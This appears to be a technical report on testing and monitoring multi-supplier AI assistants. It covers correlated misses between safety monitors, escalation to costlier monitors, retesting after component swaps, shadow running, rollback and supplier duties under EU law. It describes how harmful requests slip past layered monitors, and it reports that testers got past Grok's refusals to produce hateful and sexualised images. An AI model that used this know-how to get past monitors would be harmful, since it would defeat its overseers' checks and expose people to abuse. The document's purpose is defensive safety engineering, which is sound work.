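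Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models write by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their responses together, and picked groups of five models that differed most. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. D could use this method to shortlist monitors without any labelled harmful requests, but it would still have to measure what the chosen monitors miss.

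### Estimating the overlap from a labelled sample

The test without blocking that D uses to choose its monitors also measures their overlap. With 500 harmful requests, the results might look like this:

| | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor catches | 390 | 10 | 400 |
| First monitor misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The first monitor misses 20 percent and the second 10 percent, as before. They share 40 misses, when independent monitors would share 10. The second monitor therefore misses 40 percent of what the first missed, and the joint miss rate is 8 percent. The 95 percent range for that rate is about 6 to 11 percent, which rules out the 2 percent expected from independent monitors. D should make the same table for harmless requests to see how much the false alarms overlap.

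The estimate's accuracy depends on how D collects its sample. If D takes its harmful requests from those its monitors have flagged, the sample can't contain any that both monitors missed. A random sample avoids this, but if one request in a thousand is harmful, reviewing 10,000 requests would turn up only about ten harmful ones. D will probably have to take most of its harmful requests from a purpose-built test set and make a separate table for each kind of harm.

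Wrong labels can also make the monitors' misses seem to overlap more than they do. If 20 of the 500 requests are actually harmless, both monitors will rightly let nearly all of them through, and these will make up about half of the 40 apparent shared misses. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), correcting the labels lowered a guard model's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. D should have people recheck the 40 shared misses first, because most of the wrong labels will be there.

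D can't avoid labelling by counting how often the monitors agree. Gorbett and colleagues tried asking two models about a statement and its opposite, which needs no labels. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, but this check could prove only 2 to 11 percent. It can't detect a shared mistake when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

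The table also assumes that the monitors only read and flag. Some safeguards change the request or the way the model answers it, which affects what later safeguards receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time and estimated that attacks would succeed against all six together 47 percent of the time. When they attacked the assembled system, the rate was 57 percent. With a seventh safeguard added, the system refused 83 percent of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60 percent expected from the separate results. These tests used an older model and safeguards that mostly did little against the attack, so the differences may not be the same size in other systems, but they are another reason to test safeguards together.

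The overlap can also change when people try to get past the monitors. In the same study, the guard model let through 3 percent of one kind of attack and 19 percent of another.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier monitor

D can save money by having a cheap monitor read every request and pass only the suspicious ones to a costly monitor, which makes the decision. The cheap monitor can then flag much more freely, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

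Suppose D makes the first monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. It sends 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests to the second monitor, about 5 percent of the total. If the second monitor costs 100 times as much to run as the first, the average cost per request, in units of one cheap check, is

1 + 0.0509 × 100 ≈ 6.1

Running the costly monitor on everything would cost 100.

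The drawback is that a harmful request gets through if either monitor misses it. The cheap monitor misses 50 and the costly one misses 100, so the total is 150 minus the number that both miss. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 5, and 145 get through. If both miss the same 40, 110 get through. Shared misses therefore reduce the total in this design, though it can't fall below the 100 that the costly monitor misses.

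The table compares the options for one day. The column for shared misses assumes 80 of them when either monitor can block and 40 in the escalation design. False alarms are independent throughout.

| Design | Harmful requests let through, independent misses | Harmful requests let through, shared misses | Harmless requests blocked | Requests the costly monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 200 | 200 | 4,995 | None |
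| Costly monitor alone | 100 | 100 | 4,995 | 1,000,000 |
| Either can block | 20 | 80 | 9,965 | About 994,000 |
| Cheap monitor passes cases to the costly one | 145 | 110 | About 250 | 50,900 |

The estimate of 250 is probably too low. Both monitors are likely to flag the same borderline requests, and if all the costly monitor's false alarms were among the requests passed to it, D would still block 4,995 harmless requests.

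D can also let the cheap monitor decide the clear cases at both ends. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system that allows requests with a probe score at or below a threshold *t*₁, blocks those at or above a higher threshold *t*₂, and sends the rest to a language model. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8 percent of cases gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The paper also reports beating Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its running cost.

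When few cases go to the costly monitor, most of the cost can come from the cheap one. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues used a first monitor that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Counting one use of the second monitor as 1, the cost per request was

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

so the first monitor accounted for about 77 percent of it. The probe that later replaced it removed nearly all of that share. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as a first stage, after finding that they performed about as well as monitors built on medium-sized language models.

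Anthropic's later system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the second monitor's at 0.45, so a high probe score can still block a request that the second monitor alone would narrowly allow.

### A third monitor or a better second one

If both monitors can block and their correlation is 0.5, 80 harmful requests a day still get through. D could add a third monitor or replace the second with a more accurate one.

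If the replacement catches 95 percent of harmful requests with the same false alarm rate, it misses 50, so at most 50 can get past both monitors. To match that, a third monitor would have to catch at least 30 of the 80 harmful requests that the first two missed. It would also flag about 4,945 more harmless requests if its false alarms were independent of theirs.

A third monitor's overall catch rate doesn't show whether it can do this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

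effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · ρ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18, up from 1.96 with five models. It describes a panel that votes, so D can't use it to calculate the catch rate of monitors that can each block a request. The number of sentences that all nine models got wrong is more relevant to D. It was 51 out of 1,000, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. People also had trouble agreeing on some of these sentences, which may account for part of the overlap.

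Accuracy also mattered more than independence in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. When they replaced models' written verdicts with probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts, so nearly all the improvement came from better accuracy.

A third monitor makes more sense if it receives information the others lack, such as the photo when the first two read only text.

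D has to compare the candidates at the same false alarm rate. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B missed 8 percent of harmful content but flagged 85 percent of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of harmful content and flagged 10 percent of harmless content.

In D's sample of 500, the first two monitors both missed the same 40 requests. A third monitor with a 0.5 percent false alarm rate would have to catch at least 15 of those 40 to guarantee a joint miss rate as low as with the better second monitor.

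## Replacing a component and testing again

D's measurements apply only to the versions it tested, and one of those will eventually change. A may release a better encoder, C may retire its old generator, or D may move B's model to a cheaper hosting company. A better component usually improves the product, but it can also make it worse, even after the integrator retrains everything that depends on that component.

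### How a better part can make a worse whole

Suppose an integrator replaces one component with another that scores better on the same test, then retrains a later component on the new output. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the replacement a self-defeating improvement if the later component does worse on its own test than it did before.

To explain how this happens, the team takes the later component's error above the lowest possible and splits it into three parts:

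excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from information that the earlier component doesn't pass on. For example, an encoder might get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same embedding, which would leave a later model with little information for identifying the breed. Approximation error arises when the information is there but the later model is too simple to use it. Estimation error arises when the later model could use the information but has too few training examples to learn how. More training data for the later model reduces only the estimation error.

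Replacing one of two components that work side by side can also make the pair worse, because the new version may miss more of the cases that the other component misses. In the sample of 500 harmful requests, D's first monitor missed 100, the second missed 50, and both missed the same 40. Suppose a new first monitor misses only 60, but these include all 50 that the second misses. The new monitor is better on its own, but 50 harmful requests now get past the pair instead of 40.

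Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares pictures from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which gives a depth map. Separate detectors use the map to find cars and pedestrians. The team replaced a depth model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in the shift, and the shift error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two kinds of detector on the new maps. The table gives the detectors' scores for placing objects in three dimensions, where higher is better.

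| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Although the average error was lower with the new model, the error beyond 40 metres rose from 1.12 to 1.20, while the error within 20 metres fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Most cars are fairly far away, so the new model was worse at the distances that matter for detecting them, which makes this upstream error. The fall for cars is only about one point and is reported without a margin of error, so the result for pedestrians is stronger evidence.

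The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the maps had improved. Training on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, probably made the detector worse at recognising near ones. When the team trained Point-RCNN only on near pedestrians, the new maps raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, but this was only about the same as the 34.42 it had reached with the old maps and ordinary training. Frustum PointNet did gain, reaching 46.14.

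Perfect depth maps gave much higher scores, so more accurate depth generally helps. But A's average score for a new encoder isn't enough for D. D also needs to know which kinds of photo the new encoder handles worse than the old one did, and whether the assistant's users send them.

### Bing goes back a version

In December 2024 Microsoft moved Bing Image Creator to PR16, a new version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and promised faster and better pictures. Microsoft had found PR16 "a bit better on average" than the previous version, PR13, in its own tests, according to *Microsoft nixes its Dall-E upgrade after image quality complaints* (Tarantola, 2025). But many users called the new pictures cartoonish and lifeless. In January 2025 Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, said the company had reproduced some of the problems and would go back to PR13 until it could fix them.

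The rollback started more than a week before the announcement and needed another two to three weeks. By January 8, according to Neowin, it had reached all Pro users and about a quarter of the requests that used boosts, Bing's credits for faster pictures. The complaints were about quality, but if PR16 had instead weakened a safeguard, some users would have stayed on the faulty version for most of a month after Microsoft began to withdraw it.

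### The same weights on different hosts

A pipeline can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies run them for customers. After complaints about unreliable tool calls, which are a model's instructions to other software, Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to other hosts. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists the November 2025 results for two models. The table shows the percentage of tool calls with a valid format at some of the hosts.

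| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fireworks | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepInfra | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| Chutes | 96.7 | 83.1 |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4 | 95.7 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

A host that ran one model perfectly could still have trouble with the next, so D can't approve a host once and reuse the result. These figures are a year old, and the hosts may have fixed the faults since.

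Moonshot also measured how closely each host agreed with Moonshot's own service about when to make a tool call. Groq's calls for K2 0905 all had a valid format, but its agreement score was 69.5 percent, below Moonshot's minimum of 80 percent. Moonshot chose that minimum after running its own service several times and finding that the score averaged only 84 percent, because the model picks its words partly at random. D can set its own limits the same way, by running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

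The faults can lie entirely in the software around the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. In most of the failures, vLLM had left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. It also turned some empty messages into stray code in the prompt, and it discarded usable calls whose labels were slightly wrong. After fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid.

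The model still sometimes called tools that the current request hadn't offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. This fault bears on safety, and Moonshot's service prevents it by restricting what the model can write, but vLLM didn't at the time. An integrator who moved from Moonshot's service to vLLM would have lost this safeguard without changing the model.

Moonshot AI later released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, which cover settings, text in images, questions about images, long answers in mathematics, tool calls and programming. The set includes long answers because they expose faults that short tests miss, such as damage from compressing the weights. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. None of them measures refusals, so D would have to add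 its own harmful requests to test them.

### Grok changes its generator

The Grok case comes closest to a safety failure after a swap. In August 2024 xAI attached Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 to its chatbot. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* describes some restrictions on nudity and a few crime scenes, but users easily made violent pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Grok with hateful prompts that summer. Grok produced pictures for 80 percent of them, 30 percent without a refusal and 50 percent after the testers worked around its refusals.

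In December 2024 xAI switched to its own generator, Aurora, which The Decoder's *xAI's new Aurora model creates ultra-realistic AI images with Grok 2* (2024) describes as highly realistic. Aurora's restrictions on pictures of politicians and celebrities seemed "pretty much in line" with the old generator's, according to Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back*. The following month Signify, a company that tracks online abuse in sport, said reports of abuse had risen since the update. The Guardian's *'Just the start'* (2025) describes realistic racist pictures of football players and managers among the results.

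The same restrictions plausibly did less good once the pictures became more convincing. But X, the social network where Grok runs, had made the chatbot free only days before Aurora appeared, which let many more people use it. The Guardian's reporting also doesn't allow a direct comparison, because it gives no result for Aurora on the campaign group's prompts.

Aurora also accepted a new kind of input. xAI said it could edit pictures that users supplied, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024). A year later, users flooded Grok's account on X with requests to undress people in real photos. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies Aurora as the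 generator. xAI had a year to change Aurora and the rules around it, so the swap alone can't explain what happened. Still, an integrator who kept using a test set written for a generator that accepted only text would not have tested uploaded photos.

Later restrictions worked better on Grok's account than on its website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that, around the new year, about half of a sample of 20,000 pictures from the account showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share was below 10 percent, but the website and app still produced much more explicit pictures. If D offers its assistant through a website, an app and a service for developers, it has to test all three after replacing a component. The UK regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant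 changes.

These public cases mostly involve losses of quality, and in none of them was a safety failure clearly traced to a swap. This is only weak reassurance, because safety failures are harder to notice than ugly pictures. A weakened refusal is visible only when somebody sends a harmful request, and that person has no reason to complain about getting what they wanted, so D can't wait for complaints to reveal the problem.

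### Recording what runs

Before replacing a component, D needs an exact record of the old system, or it won't know what it is comparing the new one with. For each component, D should record the model's name, the version of the weights, the host, the serving software and its settings, and the template that formats the prompt. It should keep the projectors and each monitor's threshold under the same version number, since they are specific to that combination of parts.

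C runs its generator on its own servers, so D should ask for a dated version that won't change. Whether C has to announce changes depends on the companies' agreement. If C offers only its latest version, D can send it a fixed set of prompts every day and run the full tests if refusals, style or the monitors' scores shift suddenly.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

D can use the place of the change to decide what to test first.

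| What changed | What D may have to retrain | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A's image or speech encoder | The projector, sometimes B's model, and any probe on the embeddings | Harmful requests with photos and recordings, then dark or altered photos |
| B's language model | The projectors and any probe inside the model | Refusals for every form of input, then the descriptions it writes for C |
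| C's generator | Usually nothing, as C runs it | Unsafe prompts sent straight to C, then the image monitor's catch rate |
| The host of a model | Nothing | Settings, output format and refusals, compared with the old host |
| A monitor | Nothing | What it misses that the other monitors miss too |

If C had built a safeguard into the old generator's text encoder, D could expect it to carry over only if the new generator used the same encoder.

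After any of these changes, D also has to repeat the end-to-end tests, including the constructed cases of combination harm. Running all of them for every small update may be impractical. Teams working on ordinary software save work by rerunning only the tests that depend on changed files, but this doesn't work for trained models. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method selected no tests when it was based on the program code, which hadn't changed, and every test when it was based on the weight files, which always had.

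Their alternative uses a less demanding test to decide when to run a more demanding one. They worked with a simulated pair of robot arms that fits a peg into a hole in four phases, each controlled by its own module. They trained four versions of every module and examined 48 possible swaps, using the same 100 starting positions before and after each swap so that neither version could benefit from easier positions.

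The average effect of a swap was misleading here too. Replacing the module for the reaching phase made almost no difference on average, but individual swaps raised the success rate by as much as 55 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 59. One version of that module succeeded 88 percent of the time when it controlled the whole task alone, while no other module in the collection exceeded 32 percent. The average was near zero because the gains from swapping that version in offset the losses from swapping it out.

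The team measures each module's success rate alone once and reuses the result. If the old and new modules' rates differ by at least 10 points, the team relies on that comparison. If the difference is smaller, it runs the whole system. Of the 48 swaps, 24 lowered the success rate or left it unchanged, and the team counted these as regressions.

| Rule | Correct decisions (%) | Regressions missed | Share of full tests run (%) |
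|---|---|---|---|
| Test the module alone | 75.0 | 11 of 24 | 0 |
| Test the whole system when the modules score closely | 81.25 | 9 of 24 | 50 |
| Always test the whole system | 75.0 | 12 of 24 | 100 |

Always running the full test did no better than always running the quicker one, because a swap passed the full test if success fell by less than 5 points, while the answer key counted any fall as a regression. The combined rule beat full testing by three swaps, which could be chance. It also beat a rule that ran the same number of full tests on randomly chosen swaps.

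D can usefully reserve the more demanding tests for cases where the simpler ones give close results. But a rule that misses 9 of 24 regressions is too weak a basis for releasing a new component, and the study measured only whether the robot finished its task. D can reject a new version early if it does badly on a component test, but should accept one only after testing the whole assistant.

### How many prompts a comparison takes

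A small test often won't show that a new version fails twice as often as the old one. Suppose the old assistant gives a harmful result on 1 percent of test prompts and the new one on 2 percent. If D runs 100 prompts on each, the new version will look at least as safe as the old one about 39 percent of the time.

The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

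where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference between equally good versions at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one. For rates of 1 and 2 percent,

*n* = 7.84 · (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The number depends heavily on the rates.

| Old failure rate (%) | New failure rate (%) | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
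| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 5 | 280 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 23,500 |

D can use fewer prompts by running both versions on the same ones. The bracket in the formula then becomes the share of prompts on which exactly one version fails. If the new version also fails on half of the prompts that the old one fails on, the old version alone fails on 0.5 percent of prompts and the new version alone on 1.5 percent. These add up to 2 percent, so *n* falls to about 1,600. D should run the old version again alongside the new one, with the same judge, instead of reusing last year's scores. Otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the assistant.

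Hard prompts help too, because both versions fail on them more often. With 200 hard prompts, D can distinguish a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. These prompts are useful for comparing versions, but not for estimating how often users will encounter a failure.

Finding no failures in 300 requests supports a limit of 1 percent, as before. For any number of requests *n*, the limit follows from the chance of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

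(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Suppose D tested the old assistant on 3,000 requests and, after the swap, tested the new one on only 300, with no failures in either test. The upper limit D can claim for the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the versions are equally safe either. If the old version fails on 10 of 1,000 requests and the new one on 14 of another 1,000, the difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from about −0.6 to 1.4. The difference isn't significant, but the new version might be failing more than twice as often. D should decide before the test how large an increase it could accept, and approve the swap only if the whole range is below that limit.

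In Qin and colleagues' robot tests, always testing the whole system gave the right decision 75 percent of the time with all 100 starting positions, but seemed to do so 85 percent of the time with only the first 30. The smaller test was too coarse to detect many of the small losses.

### Resetting the monitors

A monitor's threshold suits the outputs D used to set it. Suppose D's image monitor scores each picture and flags those above 0.80, which includes 0.5 percent of harmless pictures from C's old generator. The new generator has a different style, and 1.5 percent of its harmless pictures score above 0.80. If every harmless request led to a picture, D's million requests a day would produce about 15,000 false alarms instead of 5,000.

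To reset the threshold, D can collect harmless pictures from the new generator and find the score that only 0.5 percent of them exceed. D needs a large sample, because even with 10,000 pictures, a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percent could produce the expected 50 or so flags.

A higher threshold will also let more harmful pictures through, so D has to measure the catch rate again on harmful pictures from the new generator. If the rate has dropped too far, D has to retrain the monitor, replace it or accept more false alarms. D also has to redo the table of what two monitors miss together, since the new generator's harmful pictures may be hard for both to catch.

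### Running the new part unseen

A new component can pass every prepared test and still fail on real requests. D can look for such failures with shadow running, in which the old and new versions receive the same requests but users see only the old version's results. Each description from B's model would go to both C's old generator and its new one, and D's monitors would judge both pictures.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested shadow running as one stage of a longer process. The process first checks a new version's interface, permissions and behaviour, and whether the system can still recover from the new version's failures. The new version is then tested in isolation and run in shadow before it takes over. Monitoring continues after that so that the system can return to the old version. The team tried this on a simulated robot arm with a mix of good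 upgrades and deliberately faulty ones. The table shows results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs. An unsafe activation is a new version that led to unsafe behaviour once in use.

| Approach | Tasks completed (%) | Unsafe activations (%) | Policy violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Every upgrade at once | 72.9 | 60.0 | 28.2 |
| Staged upgrades | 67.4 | 0 | 9.4 |

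The staged process avoided every unsafe activation but kept only about a quarter of the improvement in completed tasks, 1.9 points out of 7.4. Qin and colleagues write that it preserved most of the benefit. These figures don't support that claim, although the difference between the two ways of upgrading could be due to chance. The result of zero unsafe activations is probably optimistic too, because the team built faults of the same kinds that the process checks for.

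The stages found different problems. Isolated tests accounted for 60 percent of the detections and shadow running for the other 40 percent. Isolated tests never caught new versions that kept retrying an action, because the retrying showed up only with live timing. The team estimates, mostly from recorded data rather than a repeat of the experiment, that 6.2 percent of activations would have been unsafe without shadow running.

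Shadow running raises problems that didn't arise in the robot study. D would pay C for two pictures per request. If the new component runs at another company, users' material goes there before D has approved the component, so D needs the users' permission or has to limit the trial to requests from volunteers. If a component can place orders or send messages, D has to switch off those actions in the shadow copy.

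Ordinary traffic also contains too few harmful requests to compare how the versions handle them, so D still needs the prepared test set for that. Shadow running is better at revealing problems nobody anticipated, such as a generator that mishandles Portuguese descriptions or takes twice as long in the evening.

Once the results look good, D can give the new version to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, and so on, with limits set in advance for complaints, flags and confirmed harm at each step. On D's traffic, 1 percent is 10,000 requests a day. A fault that affects one request in a hundred would then affect about 100 requests a day, compared with 10,000 if every user had the new version.

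### Keeping a way back

D should be able to go back to the old version quickly, and should practise this. In the robot study, going back worked only about 80 percent of the time when the team disturbed the sensors, movements or surroundings after an upgrade. For Bing, it worked but took weeks.

D should keep the old component ready to run, along with the parts that were matched to it, until the new version has handled enough real traffic for D to make the same claims about it as about the old one. An old encoder needs its old projector, and the monitors need the thresholds and probes that D fitted to the old versions.

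If the component is hosted, D may lose the option, because C can switch off the old generator whenever C chooses. D then needs another way to fail safely. For example, the windowsill assistant can stop drawing and still tell the user which plant to move.

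## Dividing duties among suppliers and the integrator

D needs C's help to return to C's old generator and to run several of the checks it would like to make on it. Integrators are often in this position, because each company can inspect and change only its own component. The company that users complain to may have no access to the component that failed.

### Access without responsibility

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. A worker writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The result is a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. Every component may have worked as its maker intended, and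 typically no single company can see the whole sequence.

Auditors usually test either the model alone or the finished product. Testing the product can reveal that something went wrong, but often not which components combined to cause it. Neumann and Singh want audits to also trace how components interact. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it doesn't establish how much harm ordinary end-to-end tests would miss.

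The clearest gap in oversight of D's assistant is inside C's generator. Monitoring the unfinished picture would require C's access to it and D's knowledge of the request, and nobody has both unless the two companies agree to share them.

An integrator usually knows which components it takes directly, but it may not know what went into them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever developers build from it. Suppose C's text encoder and D's monitor on the descriptions both derive from the same version of CLIP. D would treat the monitor as an independent check, although the two may misread the same prompts. D can discover the shared origin only if C discloses which encoder it uses.

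Information also loses accuracy as companies pass it along. Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool whose developer has to explain each decision but relies on other companies' models to process the applications. An explanation here is a table of numbers showing how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. Each company estimates one for its own model, and the developer multiplies them together. In a chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the result is at most

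*K*ᵈ⁻¹ · (error in the first model's explanation) + errors added along the way

where *K* depends on the models and on how precise the estimates are. If *K* is 2 and the chain has five models, the first company's error can count 16 times. If *K* is below 1, this limit doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations became less accurate as the chain grew longer. An applicant following one would have had to change more to reverse the decision than an applicant following an explanation computed on the whole system. The developer could query the whole chain instead, but Hopkins and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation. That is practical for a few serious incidents, and in those cases the developer should query the whole chain rather than combine its suppliers' explanations of their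 own models.

### What to ask of each supplier

D needs four things from A, B and C. They supply the assumptions and guarantees that a contract between components has to state.

- **The tested input range.** A should report which kinds of photo and recording it tested, with separate results for dark photos and different accents. C should list the languages of the descriptions it tested.
- **Known failures.** These should come as separate rates for each kind of harm.
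- **Version notices.** D needs notice before a supplier changes the weights, the serving software, a safety filter or another developer's model inside the component. The old version should stay available while D repeats its tests.
- **Logs or replay access.** Replay access lets D run a component again at the version it used before, changing one input and keeping everything else the same. For C's generator, this includes the random noise from which the picture started.

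Published documentation may contain much less. OpenAI released CLIP with a model card, a short document on the model's intended uses and limits. OpenAI puts every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope there because its assessment found a strong need for task-specific testing. It also advises using CLIP only in English and reports that the model has trouble counting objects and making fine distinctions. Those warnings would help D, since telling two similar plants apart requires a fine distinction. But the card doesn't cover how the encoder will affect the refusals of a language model attached to it, so an integrator that builds a product on CLIP has to produce that evidence itself.

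### Keeping the evidence together

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose six requirements for pipelines that trade or detect fraud:

1. Testers attack the pipeline at its entrance and judge what comes out at the end.
2. A written agreement for each interface lists the data that must not cross it.
3. The company samples the outputs of all stages together during live use, and takes larger samples from riskier pipelines.
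4. A named person answers for the whole pipeline, separately from the people in charge of its components.
5. The company records each supplier's model and version for every request.
6. Suppliers give replay access to every stage that makes decisions.

The second requirement covers a fault that component tests can't find. In Aldridge and Krawciw's example, a language model should receive only a transaction number and a risk score, but a later change also sends it free text containing a full account number. Both components work correctly, but private data has left the company. D could ban names and addresses from its descriptions, in case a letter is lying on the windowsill.

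Only the sixth requirement comes with an experiment. In a simulated trading system whose behaviour changed partway through, a monitor with replay access raised the alarm after 7 periods, while one that could see only decisions and outcomes took 55. Over a wider range of settings, the monitor without replay was about three times slower on average. Replay compares each decision with what the same model would have decided on different inputs, so unrelated noise cancels out. D gets a similar benefit when it tests two versions on the same prompts, but the simulation can't show how much sooner D would notice a change in an image generator.

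In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes checking such evidence automatically before a release. Each safety claim becomes a record containing the property, the measurement, the result, the conditions, a link to the test logs and a fingerprint of the exact file tested, which changes if the file changes. Some claims depend on others. For example, a search model's accuracy counts only if another record shows that its training finished properly. If a required record is missing or a result is too low, the software blocks the release.

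For D, this would mean that a new version of B's model must be tested before it goes live, even if the old version passed its tests. D can fingerprint A's and B's models because it has the files. It can't fingerprint C's generator, so C would have to state the version with every picture.

The framework's rules for combining scores are weaker than its record-keeping. Zhao suggests giving two models that vote together the lower of their robustness scores, so that 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. That would be too high for a pipeline, because two components that succeed on 80 and 60 percent of requests may both succeed on only 40 percent. No rule of this kind detects combination harm either. D should therefore require a record of an end-to-end test result instead of calculating it from the other records.

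Zhao's worked example also doesn't show the software blocking a release. A chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 percent in use, and the software automatically restores the previous version. Zhao attributes the rise to questions on topics that the chatbot's documents cover poorly. An older version would probably handle those questions no better.

The table applies both proposals to the windowsill assistant. D would block a release if anything in the last column were missing or belonged to an older version.

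| What needs checking | Who checks it | Evidence D needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders on difficult photos and recordings | A, then D on material like its users' | A's tested range and known failures, and D's own results |
| Refusals when B's model receives embeddings | D | B's results on text, and D's results on the version it trained |
| The description sent to C | D before sending, C on arrival | A list of forbidden data and a log of what D sent |
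| The inside of C's generator | C | The version, failure rates by category and replay access |
| Photo, question, answer and sketch together | D | End-to-end results, including combination harm |
| The release as a whole | A named person at D | All of the above, for the versions about to go live |

### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. D is the assistant's provider under the Act because it offers the assistant under its own name.

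The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as a safety component of a medical device. A plant assistant isn't one of them. Article 25, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, covers cases where somebody turns such an assistant into a high-risk system. If an employer adapted D's assistant to screen applicants, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. D would have to give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. D could avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

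Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover everything on D's list, though the article doesn't mention version notices or replay. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

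Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* reserves that term for models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An encoder that produces only embeddings does none of these, so it probably falls outside the definition. The builder of a high-risk system could therefore insist on an agreement with B even if B's weights are free, but not with the developer of an open encoder, even though refusals can weaken where the encoder connects to B's model.

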